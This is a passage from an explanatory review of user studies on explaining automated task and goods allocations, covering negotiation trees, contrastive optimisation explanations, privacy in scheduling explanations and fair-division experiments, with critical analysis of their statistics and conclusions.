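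The two scenarios also differed in more than length. The participant was the weaker partner in one and the stronger in the other, and the objectors may have been different people. There were also very few objectors. With five people rating, the fall from 4.0 to 3.4 is a total of three points, the same as three students each rating the explanation one point lower. To test the effect of length, the researchers would have had to vary it within one scenario.

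### The statistical tests

Zahedi and colleagues compared the three explanations with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether average ratings differ by more than the scatter of individual ratings would predict. The difference in convincingness ratings would be very unlikely if the explanations were equally convincing (F(2, 24) = 8.96, p = 0.001). Understandability ratings showed no sign of a difference (F(2, 24) = 0.04, p = 0.96).

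The second number in brackets is the number of ratings minus the number of explanations, so each test used a small sample of 27 ratings, nine per explanation.

Nine is fewer than the total of eleven objections, six in the cooking scenario and five in the class project. The averages in the table fit six and five raters, so the tests seem to have used fewer ratings than the table. Perhaps the researchers left out the two students who chose a foil other than the predicted one, or perhaps two students objected in both scenarios and the researchers counted them once.

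A second test, Kruskal-Wallis, uses only the order of the ratings. It ranks all 27 from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks for each explanation. For convincingness, the sums were 172.5 for the tree, 140 for the verbose explanation and 65.5 for the vacuous one (p = 0.003). The average ranks were about 19, 16 and 7, so the vacuous explanation was far behind the other two, which were fairly close.

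The paper does not separately report whether students found the tree more convincing than the verbose explanation. Applying Dunn's test, a standard follow-up to Kruskal-Wallis, to the published rank sums gives a p-value of about 0.3. So there is good evidence that the tree convinced these students more than a bare assertion did, but not that it convinced them more than a full list of costs did. The second comparison matters more in practice because a manager can already show people the costs and needs a reason to build a negotiation simulator instead.

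Both tests also treat the 27 ratings as coming from 27 different people, although each objector rated all three explanations. This mistake could have made the published p-values too large or too small, and determining which would require the individual ratings. If some students rated everything high and others rated everything low, the p-values are too large, because a test comparing each student's own ratings would have found the differences more easily. If students marked one explanation down in order to mark another up, the p-values are too small.

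Failing to find a difference between small groups doesn't show that there is none, so Zahedi and colleagues also tested whether any difference in understandability was small enough to ignore (an equivalence test). They set the limit at 1.5 points. Both 90% confidence intervals they report (−0.7 to 1.2 and −0.6 to 0.8) lie within that limit, and they conclude that the explanations were equally understandable.

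A limit of 1.5 points is very loose on a scale from 1 to 5, where ratings can differ by at most 4. In the class project, the tree was rated one point more convincing than the verbose explanation, and that difference would also fall within the limit. The first interval is consistent with one explanation being more than a point easier to understand than another. The students found all three explanations fairly easy to understand, but there were too few students to tell which was easiest.

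Small samples are common in this field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that researchers rarely justified the number of participants in user studies of explainable AI. This study's design made the problem worse, since only 11 of the 76 verdicts from its 38 students were objections. Recruiting enough objectors would have required several times as many students, or allocations they were more likely to dislike.

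### Graduate students who saw only the tree

The paper-writing study had more objectors, 18 in all. They saw only the negotiation tree and said whether it was understandable and whether it was convincing. Most found it understandable and moderately convincing. Without a second explanation for comparison, it is hard to know whether "moderately convincing" is a good result. The two studies used different response scales, so their answers can't go in the same table.

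The most useful evidence comes from the six students who found the tree unconvincing or only slightly convincing. Zahedi and colleagues concluded from their comments that most of them had not understood the cost calculations at each step. Some thought the program had ignored the quality of the paper, although the tree included the team's overall cost. Others said that a breakdown of the calculations or a description alongside the tree would have made it more convincing.

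So at least some of these graduate students could not follow the explanation, and that seems to be part of why it didn't persuade them. An average rating would not have shown this. The comments also suggest that putting the tree into words would be a fairly easy improvement. The later paper says this is possible and gives an example, but the researchers don't report comparing a worded version with a diagram.

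The early version of the paper concludes that the explanations are "understandable and moderately convincing". The abstract of the 2024 version omits "moderately" and reports that students judged them "convincing and easy to comprehend". The newer wording is defensible for the cooking and class-project ratings, but it also covers the paper-writing study, which the earlier wording described more accurately.

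### Self-reported understanding

All the scores for understanding in these studies are self-reported. The filter questions had right and wrong answers, but they were about the scenario. The researchers could easily have added a similar question about the tree, such as who would reject the foil or what that person would offer instead.

More recent experiments cast doubt on whether ratings can replace such questions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict an AI's decisions using explanations that varied in correctness. Their ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI, correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but no rating correlated above 0.24 with how well people predicted the decisions. When the explanations were 55% correct, 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59%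 when the explanations were fully correct.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found a similar gap when people used explanations to identify an AI agent's goal. Users rated two of the explanation methods about equally for ease and understanding, yet their accuracy with the two differed by about 20%. With one of those methods, more confident users were right less often.

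Neither experiment was about allocations, and a short negotiation tree may be easier to judge than the behaviour of a trained AI agent. But the results make it risky to treat the 3.8 for the tree in the class project, or the 4.5 in the cooking scenario, as a measure of comprehension. A student could easily follow "Jonas will reject this" without understanding why he would.

Researchers in this kind of setting can measure people's performance as well as their ratings. Schneider and colleagues, who cite the negotiation method as earlier work, tested whether people could find and fix errors in a plan, which requires more than feeling well informed.

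### Acceptance and trust

Both studies asked people how understandable and convincing the explanation was. The published accounts don't mention asking any objector whether they now accepted the allocation. This leaves untested the assumption that a rational person who has seen the tree will accept the proposal. Zahedi and colleagues could have tested it by offering the same options again after the explanation and counting how many people switched.

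The ratings don't show whether students would accept the allocation. A student might give the tree 4 out of 5 because it is a good argument but still prefer the foil (the alternative allocation), thinking the co-worker is bluffing. Another might find the tree unconvincing but accept the allocation to avoid a quarrel.

*Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, a doctoral dissertation (Zahedi, 2023), acknowledges that the task-allocation work did not directly investigate trust, but considers it reasonable to infer that clear contrastive explanations help to build it. This may well be true, but an explanation can also lower trust, for example by showing Mira that the program has an out-of-date figure for Jonas. The dissertation adds that users can be assured the allocation is "optimized for their benefit", which overstates what the program does. The program looks for an allocation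 that nobody would reject, which can be far from the best one for any particular person.

### Who the results apply to

The basic design was reasonable. Zahedi and colleagues questioned only participants who objected to the allocation, and so had at least some reason to want an explanation. An answer to "why not this other allocation?" is of little use to someone who never wanted the other allocation, and contented participants might have rated the explanations carelessly. The study also compared the tree with both a bare assertion and full disclosure, which is a harder test than comparing it with nothing. Finally, it tested the method on people at a time when, as Zahedi and colleagues point out, much work on explanations had been purely engineering.

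It is less clear how far the results apply outside the study. The students only played a role and never had to do the tasks, so a student playing a sous-chef could calmly consider whether the chef would reject an offer.

The students' training also matters, because people who study computer science or industrial engineering often meet tree diagrams and optimisation problems in their courses. A negotiation tree should therefore look more natural to them than to most people. A shop assistant or a nurse might find the same diagram baffling, or mistake it for a record of a real conversation.

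## Explaining a bad outcome by showing what the alternative would cost others

A program can also answer Mira by replanning the week with her wish granted and showing her who would be worse off, without simulating an argument with Jonas. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) developed a general method of this kind, called CMAoE, in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*. They tested it on students to whom they had deliberately given bad outcomes, and added a second experiment in the version published in 2024.

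### Granting the wish on paper

The method works for allocations that a central program makes by maximising or minimising a score within constraints. The program first finds the best allocation. Someone then asks why it lacks a certain property, such as Jonas doing the stock count. The program adds that property as a constraint and solves the problem again. The explanation is a list of the differences between the original solution and the new one, which is called the foil.

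In Mira's shop only one allocation grants her wish, because each person must take one job. In a larger problem, thousands might grant it, and some of them would rearrange everybody's week. Zehtabi and colleagues want a foil that scores well but stays close to the original, partly because a long list of changes could frustrate the reader. The second search therefore minimises

α f(x′) + β z(S)

Here f(x′) is the score, such as total hours, of the new allocation x′, and z(S) is the number of assignments that differ from the original solution S. The weights α and β set how much the score and the number of changes count. If a high score is good, the program maximises αf(x′) − βz(S).

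The running example is a shared storeroom. Each person gives each of their items a utility, a rating of how much it matters to them, and the program fills the room to make the total utility as high as possible. Alice asks why her bed, with a utility of 2, was left out. When the program forces it in, the only other change is that Bob's bed, with a utility of 4, comes out.

The method can report this in an abstract or a full explanation. The abstract explanation gives only the change in total utility, a loss of 2. The full explanation lists each change with its owner and utility: Alice's bed goes in (2) and Bob's bed comes out (4).

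For Mira, the abstract explanation would be that her alternative takes four more hours. The full explanation would include the seven hours Jonas needs for the count, a figure that a negotiation tree could have kept private.

This method avoids the gap in the negotiation tree's guarantee. The original allocation has the best possible score, so no allocation that grants the wish can score higher. If the wish can be granted, the program can produce an answer, though it may be that granting the wish would not lower the score.

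### Few changes or a small loss

The storage scenario in the experiment shows what the weights do. Seven people share a room with 55 units of space. Participants play Tal, who gets only a computer and a fan into the room. Tal's bed has a utility of 4 but takes up 25 units, and the room is already full. This was the full explanation:

| | Tal | Dagan | Gefen | Aviv | Ziv | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
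| Out | Computer, fan (2) | Lamp (1) | Chair (4) | Clothes (2) | Fridge, table (8) | 17 |
| In | Bed (4) | | | | | 4 |

The total falls by 13. The explanation's length, counted in changes, is eight: seven items out and one in.

Zehtabi and colleagues set α much larger than β here, so the program searched for the smallest loss. With β much larger, it would have searched for the fewest items that free 25 units. Six items are enough: Ziv's table and fridge, the room's two chairs, Aviv's clothes and one small item. That shortens the explanation to seven changes, but Noam loses a chair. If all the ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, the loss rises to between 14 and 16.

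A program that prioritizes making few changes can therefore overstate the loss from granting a wish. Tal might give up on the bed after reading that the loss would be 16, when the program could have fitted it in with a loss of 13.

To see how often the weights matter, Zehtabi and colleagues generated 100 questions in each of four domains. Length and quality both differed by less than 30% between the two settings in 189 of the 400 questions: 77 on storage, 49 on wedding seating, 33 on vehicle routing and 30 on task allocation. That is slightly under half, so the counts don't quite support their conclusion that the two settings gave similar solutions in most cases.

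### Three answers for people with a reason to complain

The first experiment had 207 computer science students, averaging about 25 years old. Each saw two or three scenarios, each with a different domain and type of explanation. The outcomes were so unfavourable that nearly everyone had a reason to want an explanation, whereas most students in the negotiation-tree study had no objection to the allocation.

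Participants rated their satisfaction with the allocation from 1 to 5. They also rated their agreement with the statement "I would like to make a complaint about my allocation", which measured their desire to complain. In the storage scenario, they then read that they had asked why the bed was left out, and received one of three answers:

- **Apology:** "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated." This was the placebo explanation.
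- **Abstract:** "Total utility would decrease." The published scenario doesn't include the size of the loss, although the method calculates it.
- **Full:** The total would fall by 13, with the table of items above.

They rated the explanation, then answered the two questions about the allocation again. These were the averages:

| Domain | Rating | Before | After apology | After abstract | After full |
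|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Satisfaction | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| | Desire to complain | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Task allocation | Satisfaction | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 2.59 |
| | Desire to complain | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Seating | Satisfaction | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| | Desire to complain | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Routing | Satisfaction | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.63 | 2.92 |
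| | Desire to complain | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

The apology changed little, but both contrastive explanations left people more satisfied and less inclined to complain in all four domains. The apology group also got a reply, so getting a reply can't by itself explain the difference.

Even so, no group's average satisfaction reached 3, the midpoint of the scale. Zehtabi and colleagues point out that the explanation did not change the bad outcome. Someone who has lost most of their storage space probably should stay dissatisfied, and it would be more worrying if a table of numbers had made them happy about it.

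The desire to complain is a closer measure of acceptance than satisfaction is, because it concerns what the person would do next. But it is still self-reported, and participants had no complaint form to fill in and no furniture at stake.

The statistical evidence is weakest for task allocation. The test of whether the change in satisfaction depended on the type of explanation gave p = 0.08 there, compared with p < 0.01 in each of the other three domains. The same test for the desire to complain gave p = 0.07. Zehtabi and colleagues still report significant advantages over the apology in all four domains, based on follow-up comparisons.

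The 0.08 is surprising, because a one-point gap between groups of 27 and 30 would normally give a clearer result. The groups may have started at different levels. The paper reports no significant difference in their starting satisfaction, but its table gives only one combined "before" average per domain, so readers can't check how much each group changed.

Some data also seem to be missing. If 207 people saw at least two scenarios each, there should be at least 414 sets of answers. Zehtabi and colleagues analysed 345 and discarded 34 because participants failed a check question, which leaves at least 35 unexplained.

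### Did people want more detail?

Participants also rated their satisfaction with the explanation itself:

| Domain | Apology | Abstract | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.64 | 2.95 | 3.17 |
| Task allocation | 1.97 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Seating | 1.65 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Routing | 2.16 | 2.87 | 3.63 |

People were significantly more satisfied with the full explanation than with the abstract one in seating and routing, but about equally satisfied with both in storage and task allocation. Zehtabi and colleagues suggest that a short answer may be enough for storage and task allocation because they are simpler problems.

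That fits how people rated the explanations but not how much they wanted to complain. In storage, people liked the two explanations about equally but wanted to complain much less after the full one (2.97 against 3.79). In task allocation, the abstract explanation did slightly better than the full one on both questions about the outcome, though the differences are small for groups of 27. The storage result shows why Kraus, who also worked on CMAoE, had wanted researchers to ask about the decision as well as the explanation.

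Zehtabi and colleagues conclude that users prefer more detailed explanations, but the experiment confounds length with content. The full storage explanation is longer than the abstract one, and it also gives the size of the loss, the names of the people affected, and what they would lose. Any of these differences could explain the preference. A version with the size of the loss but no table would have helped to separate them.

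In a 2025 study of meeting schedules by Rachmut and colleagues, most participants found explanations easier to understand when they were shorter, meaning that they cited fewer of people's preferences.

### An easy case for the program

The bed was also an unusually easy alternative to argue against, because it would fill 45% of the room by itself and so cause a large loss. If Tal had asked for the lamp instead, swapping it for the computer would have made nobody worse off, since Tal gives the two items the same utility and they take up the same space. CMAoE would have had to report a loss of zero, in effect showing that the choice was arbitrary. The experiment didn't vary the size of the loss, so it doesn't show how people react when the loss is small or zero.

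Tal might also have a good complaint that the explanation doesn't address, which is that Ziv has five items in the room and Tal has two. In the running example with Alice and Bob, the program's objective includes a bonus for the number of items stored by whoever has the fewest, but the version in the experiment maximises only total utility.

That total counts a 4 from Ziv the same as a 4 from Tal. Tal gave seven of the ten items a 1, the lowest rating, and someone who rated everything at 5 would probably have got more space. Telling Tal that the total would fall by 13 doesn't answer the objection that the total is a poor measure of what people deserve. Reducing the desire to complain is therefore a good result only if the complaint was unjustified.

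Nor does the experiment show that people understood the explanation. Like the filter questions in the negotiation-tree study, the check question was about the scenario and not the explanation. It asked, for example, what the algorithm was trying to achieve. A comprehension question might have asked what Dagan would have left in the room if Tal's bed went in. (The answer is nothing, because the lamp is Dagan's only stored item.)

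Later work on contrastive explanations has separated these outcomes more carefully. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions, distinguishes whether people prefer an explanation from whether it supports appropriate trust. It also describes Omeiza and colleagues' study of autonomous vehicles, where contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding compared with plain "why" explanations, but did make them better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

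### Contrastive against counterfactual explanations

*Contrastive Explanations of Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023), the first version of the paper, left comparisons with other methods to future work because a fair comparison would be difficult. The 2024 version compares full CMAoE explanations with counterfactual explanations from Korikov and Beck's 2021 method. The 40 participants were computer science students or graduates.

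Zehtabi and colleagues used only the storage and seating problems. The counterfactual method couldn't handle their task-allocation problem, and for routing it would have produced explanations that involved changing the distances between points on a map.

The advice in the storage scenario may have been nearly as awkward. In the published scenario, Tal's bed would need a utility above 17 to get a space, but the scale stops at 5. If participants read advice of that kind, it is not surprising that they didn't find it very useful.

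| Domain | Rating | Before | After contrastive | After counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Satisfaction | 1.37 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| | Desire to complain | 4.42 | 3.05 | 3.81 |
| Seating | Satisfaction | 3.23 | 3.09 | 3.00 |
| | Desire to complain | 3.27 | 2.59 | 2.60 |

The results don't confirm the researchers' first hypothesis, that contrastive explanations would raise satisfaction more than counterfactual ones, although the paper reports that they do. In seating, average satisfaction fell slightly after both kinds of explanation, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.9). In storage, satisfaction rose more after the contrastive explanation, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.2).

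The second hypothesis, about the desire to complain, had more support than the first. In storage, the contrastive explanation reduced this desire significantly more than the counterfactual one did (p = 0.01). In seating, the two explanations had practically the same effect.

The seating scenario seems to have failed as a test of explaining bad news because participants weren't very unhappy with their seats to begin with. Their average satisfaction started at 3.23, above the midpoint, compared with 1.14 in the first experiment, so there was less dissatisfaction for an explanation to relieve. The table also counts 42 seating responses from 40 participants, which the paper doesn't explain.

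In the seating experiment, people became less inclined to complain but no more satisfied. Perhaps they decided that a complaint would be pointless or unfair to the other guests. The experiment had no apology group, so the drop could also come from getting any reply at all, or from answering the same question twice.

Participants also rated seven statements about the explanations. In storage, contrastive explanations scored significantly higher on all seven, including self-reported understanding of how the optimisation model works (3.95 against 2.67). In seating, none of the differences was significant. Counterfactual explanations scored slightly higher there on two statements, about being satisfying and about showing how reliable the model was, although Zehtabi and colleagues write that the contrastive ones scored higher in seating too.

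The evidence favoring contrastive explanations over counterfactual ones comes from one storage scenario with about 20 people per group. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) examines the wider assumption that contrastive explanations are valuable in every context.

### Whose preferences should the explanation reveal?

CMAoE's full explanation names the people who would lose out and gives a value for each item they would lose. Students responded well to this, but the people in the storeroom scenario were imaginary. Zehtabi and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

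*A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems* (Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh, 2023) describes a program that explains a disputed decision by finding a minimal set of rules and preferences that together imply it. To protect privacy, the program chooses one with the fewest items that the person asking has no right to know.

In one example, Thanos wants a morning or afternoon shift on Tuesday. The morning went to Rose and the afternoon to Vicky, whose preferences had priority, and no two people can have the same shift. Thanos is allowed to see Rose's preferences but not Vicky's. The program cites Rose in its explanation because citing Vicky would reveal one private preference, while citing Rose reveals none.

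To test whether people care about this, the researchers asked 60 online participants to imagine working at the company. Each picked a personal scheduling constraint and then learned that the schedule didn't meet it. They chose between an explanation that named a colleague and revealed that colleague's private constraint, and one that gave only a public rule. They chose the public rule 83.4% of the time. When asked what such explanations should include in general, 88% said only public information.

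Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that people find public explanations more satisfying, but the published results show only which explanation people would pick, not how much more it satisfied them. Of those who chose the public rule, only 54% were satisfied with it, while 22% were indifferent and 24% were unsatisfied. The results don't include a matching satisfaction figure for the explanation that named a colleague.

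A public rule can also leave out what matters most to the person who loses out. "No two people can have the same shift" explains why Thanos and Rose can't both work on Tuesday morning, but not why Rose got the shift. The program's definition requires an explanation to imply the decision, which the rule alone doesn't do. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest removing any private preferences that remain in an explanation before showing it to someone, which protects Rose but may also remove the actual reason. Participants called the public version "equitable", and some may have been willing to know less in exchange for having their own preferences kept private.

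As a compromise, an earlier system gave other people's reasons but not their names. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) describes EXPRES, which was built to explain who got a desk at J.P. Morgan when the bank limited office space during the pandemic. The bank ranked four kinds of preference, from highest to lowest: a minimum number of office days, important meetings, days with one's working group, and a favourite weekday.

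Suppose Edith's favourite day is Thursday, but she doesn't get a desk that day. For each of the five people who did, EXPRES finds a preference that the schedule met and that ranks at least as high as hers. Edith could learn that three desks went to people who needed their minimum number of days, one to someone with a meeting, and one to someone working with their group. The researchers define the best explanation as the one that uses the highest-ranking reasons available.

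EXPRES can't always find reasons of this kind. In simulations with ten employees, it had no explanation for about 35% of the unmet requests for a minimum number of days, because the schedule also left that preference unmet for too many other people. CMAoE can explain an unmet wish without citing a more important preference, as long as the wish was possible to grant.

Pozanco and colleagues asked ten managers and assistants who had used the scheduling tool to write explanations for two cases. They took about three minutes per case, while EXPRES took less than a second. None of their explanations gave a valid reason for every desk. The researchers then showed 28 employees six explanations for each case, three from EXPRES and three from the managers and assistants, and asked them to pick and rank the three most satisfying.

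EXPRES explanations received 55 of the 84 picks in the first case and 51 in the second. The most popular explanation in both cases came from EXPRES, chosen by 78.6% of participants in the first and 82.1% in the second. The three human-written explanations weren't very strong, though, because the researchers chose them for variety rather than quality, and one wrongly stated that Edith hadn't asked for the day.

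One human-written explanation stated only that too many people had asked for Thursday, yet 17 of the 28 participants picked it. A similarly vague one in the second case got 14 picks. Each got more picks than one of the EXPRES explanations that accounted for every desk. Pozanco and colleagues take this as a sign that a brief, simple explanation can satisfy people who aren't looking for details. But the participants were judging explanations written for a fictitious colleague, and the study didn't measure anyone's satisfaction with a schedule. Someone who had just lost a desk might want to know why the other five people got theirs.

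## Explaining a fair division of goods to the group that shares them

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), 71 people divided real snacks that they took home afterwards, so they had a personal stake in the result, unlike the students who read about storerooms and restaurant kitchens. An algorithm first proposed a division. Participants then saw how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for, and finally they could change the result together.

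### How the algorithm divides the goods

The experiment used Spliddit, a public website that the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia built with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each person divides a fixed number of points among the goods according to how much they want each one. A person's total is the sum of the points they gave to the goods they receive. The algorithm picks the allocation with the largest product of everyone's totals.

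Suppose Mira and Jonas divide three snacks and have 100 points each:

| | Chocolate | Crisps | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Jonas | 70 | 20 | 10 |

The algorithm gives Jonas the chocolate (70 points) and Mira the crisps and the drink (40 points), for a product of 2,800. If Jonas also got the drink, the totals would still add up to 110, but the split would be 80 to 30 and the product would fall to 2,400. Multiplying the totals therefore favours the more even division.

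Lee and colleagues write that the result is envy-free, meaning that nobody would want to swap. No algorithm can guarantee this for goods that can't be split, and it fails here because Mira would rather have the chocolate. In 2016, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for this method, called envy-freeness up to one good. If Mira envies Jonas, removing some single item from his share would end her envy. Here that item is the chocolate, which is all he has, so the guarantee is of little use to her.

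### Three surveys in a fixed order

The participants came in 23 groups of two to seven. The snacks cost between $1 and $5 each, and every group had more snacks than people. Each session had three stages:

1. **First result.** People entered their points without talking to each other and saw who got what.
2. **Explanation.** They saw a step-by-step diagram of how the algorithm uses the points and what it guarantees. Then they saw a table of everyone's points for every item, with each person's share highlighted and their total.
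3. **Control.** Each person tried out other allocations alone by clicking on the table, which showed how the totals would change. The group then discussed the result and could change it.

After each stage, participants rated their agreement with "My assignment is fair" and "The overall result for the group was fair" from 1 to 7. The researchers interviewed everyone individually at the end.

Clicking on the table works much like asking for a contrastive explanation. If Mira moves the chocolate to her column and gives Jonas the other two snacks, she sees her total rise from 40 to 60 and his fall from 70 to 30. She chooses this alternative, or foil, herself and can try as many others as she likes.

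Lee and colleagues divided participants into those who first gave a rating of 6 or 7 and those who gave 5 or less. These were the average ratings:

| Rating | Participants | First result | After explanation | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | All (71) | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| | First rating 6 or 7 (44) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| | First rating 5 or less (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
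| Group's result | All (71) | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |
| | First rating 6 or 7 (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| | First rating 5 or less (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

(The later averages for all participants combine the published subgroup averages, weighted by the number of people.)

On average, the explanation slightly lowered people's fairness ratings for their own shares and slightly raised their ratings for the group's result. The control stage raised both ratings by more than 0.8 points.

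After the explanation, ratings fell among people who had been satisfied and rose among those who had been dissatisfied, but some of this would have happened without any explanation. People who start at 7 can only stay there or go down, and those who first gave an unusually low rating will tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. The interviews are better evidence that the explanation disappointed some people and reassured others.

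The paper's abstract also states that explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness didn't by itself raise perceived fairness. The study has no separate rating for this, because the second survey came after both the diagram and the table, so the claim is based on what people said in the interviews.

### Why the same table reassured some people and upset others

Before they saw the table, people guessed what the others wanted. One participant felt sorry for someone who got two unappealing items, until the table showed how much that person wanted them. A woman who got more items than her partner wondered whether her sex was the reason, then saw that he only wanted particular things. In the example, Jonas might feel cheated because he got one snack and Mira got two, until he saw that he had 70 points and she had 40.

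Mira would learn the same fact and might feel worse. In the interviews, 30 people described uneven totals as unfair. Some who had received their first choice had assumed that everyone else had too, and they lowered their ratings when they found out otherwise. Lee and colleagues warn that the interview counts don't show how common a view is.

Eight people disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness. One of them clearly understood the rule, because he correctly described it as maximising a product and said he would rather narrow the gap between the highest and lowest totals. The study had no comprehension test, so it doesn't show how many of the others understood the rule.

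The table also changed whom people blamed. Twelve participants blamed bad results on the people who had entered the points. "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," one said. This seems harsh, because participants entered their points before they saw the diagram of how the algorithm would use them. Some had spread their points widely while others had put nearly everything on one or two items, and a few were surprised by how much this mattered. People who blame their own input may never question whether the rule was good.

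The totals also made it harder to object. In one group, a participant with a single item offered it to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third participant pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, and the group did not change the allocation. Seven people said they found it hard to voice dissatisfaction when, by their own points, they should have been content.

### What the power to change the result added

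Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed their allocation. Lee and colleagues report that people in the other groups also came to see the result as fair. Seventeen participants said that trying alternatives had convinced them the algorithm's allocation might be the best available.

Discussion also brought out reasons that points can't express. One participant explained that she wanted an item for her flight, and another then felt she should have it. Others argued for whoever had the lowest total. Some people viewed the result more favorably just because somebody had offered them something, even if they didn't want it.

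It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from control, because the control stage always came last, after the explanation, and combined private experimenting with a friendly conversation. A group that could talk but not change anything would have helped separate these effects. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Hide, Not Seek* that the "IKEA effect" may have contributed, since people tend to value things more when they have helped make them.

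Later work studied the two elements separately in other kinds of algorithmic decisions. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) found that explanations made people think the system had informed them more fairly, and that the chance to contest a decision made them think the procedure was fairer. Both judgments contributed to how fair people found the decision overall.

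### Hiding what others received

If some people become unhappy when they see everyone's share, a designer could show them less. *Hide, Not Seek* tested this on 360 online workers, who imagined being pirates dividing treasure. Each saw twelve divisions and could keep their own bundle of goods or swap it for another pirate's. Two groups saw every bundle in full. In the third group, the program could hide one or two goods, which might belong to another pirate or be lost at sea.

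People in the third group swapped 0.28 times as often as those in one full-information group and 0.17 times as often as those in the other. Some of the gap arose because the groups saw different divisions. In some of the third group's questions, nothing was hidden and the participant already had the best bundle. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that withholding information makes allocations seem fairer.

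*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by partly the same team, varied what people saw and what they were asked. In five groups of 30, 150 online workers each judged ten divisions of ten goods among four pirates. Some saw only their own bundle, while others saw every bundle. Two groups also saw how much the other pirates each valued their own bundle and the participant's.

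| What participants saw | Question | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own bundle | Is your share acceptable? | 69% |
| All bundles | Is your share acceptable? | 81% |
| All bundles and others' values | Is your share acceptable? | 65% |
| All bundles | Keep or swap? | 34% kept |
| All bundles and others' values | Keep or swap? | 28% kept |

The rise from 69% to 81% is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that people find their share fairer when they see more of the other bundles. The group that saw only their own bundles also judged some deliberately small shares that the other groups never saw, and accepted these much less often. The paper reports no significant difference for the types of division that both groups judged.

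The fall from 81% to 65% is more convincing, because both groups judged the same types of division. It suggests that people accept their share less readily when they know how much the others value theirs. The extra figures may also have contributed to the fall by making the task harder, since people who saw them took longer and rated the questions as more difficult. Their tutorial had also trained them to consider the other pirates' values.

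Changing the question made a much bigger difference. Among people who saw all the bundles but not the others' values, 81% called their share acceptable, but only 34% of those offered a swap kept theirs. This doesn't show that most people thought their share was unfair, because the other pirates were fictional and a person could think a share reasonable and still take a better one without hurting anyone.

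When a selfish swap was available, participants who could see the other pirates' values made one 72% of the time, compared with 85% for participants who couldn't. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that knowing others' values reduces selfishness, but they defined a selfish swap differently for the two groups. For participants who couldn't see the values, it was any swap that raised their own value. For those who could, the swap also had to leave the other pirate worse off, which excluded 19 swaps that benefited both sides. If all 19 were made when a selfish swap was also possible, participants who could see the values took a bundle worth more to them on 82% of those occasions, which is close to the 85%.

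### Is a lower fairness rating a failure?

Satisfaction alone is a poor measure of an explanation. By that measure, the fall from 81% to 65% would probably count as a failure and the hidden goods as a success, but hiding goods made people worse at deciding when to keep the bundle they were given. Participants in that experiment could earn a bonus by collecting valuable goods. When another pirate's bundle was worth more to them, people in the hidden-goods group swapped only about a third as often as people who could see everything, because they didn't know the other bundle was better. When their own bundle was the best, they gave it up about 4.5 times as often as people in one of the full-information groups.

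In the snack study, a lower rating could mean that the explanation worked. If Mira thinks her share is fair because she assumes Jonas is no better off, and then learns that her total is 40 and his is 70, her new opinion is better informed, and she can still ask the group for a change. Lee and colleagues warn that designers who know transparency upsets people with smaller shares might show those people less information, though they might instead treat them better.

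A lower rating is a failure if people read more into the figures than the figures support. Mira and Jonas each had 100 points, so their totals show how much each received of what they wanted, but not who will enjoy the snacks more. Lee and colleagues also suspect that exact numbers drew attention to trivial gaps, such as 50 points out of 1,000. The pirates' values were even harder to compare because the researchers drew each one at random from 1 to 50. A pirate's bundle could have a high total just because that pirate's values happened to be high.

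The 2025 results don't show whether participants were confused or were competently applying a different standard of fairness. The researchers grouped divisions into five types by which formal standard of fairness they met, then compared the types in pairs. Among people who saw all the bundles, four of the ten comparisons showed a significant difference in how often people found their share acceptable. Among those who also saw the others' values, only one did. The additional information lowered acceptance without making it follow the formal standards more closely. But these standards deliberately ignore how much other people value what they get, and some participants wrote that they wanted everyone's share to be equal, so they may have been judging by equality instead.

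### Accepting a procedure without fully understanding it

People can also trust an allocation because a complicated method produced it. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a committee of 38 residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, who distributed a foundation's money to local cultural projects. They funded 43 of 121 proposals, at a cost of CHF 378,901.

The committee used a variant of the Method of Equal Shares, a voting rule that gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend. In an earlier study, *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023), 180 students compared this rule with the usual practice of funding the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. After reading one of three kinds of explanation, participants considered the Equal Shares outcome fairer.

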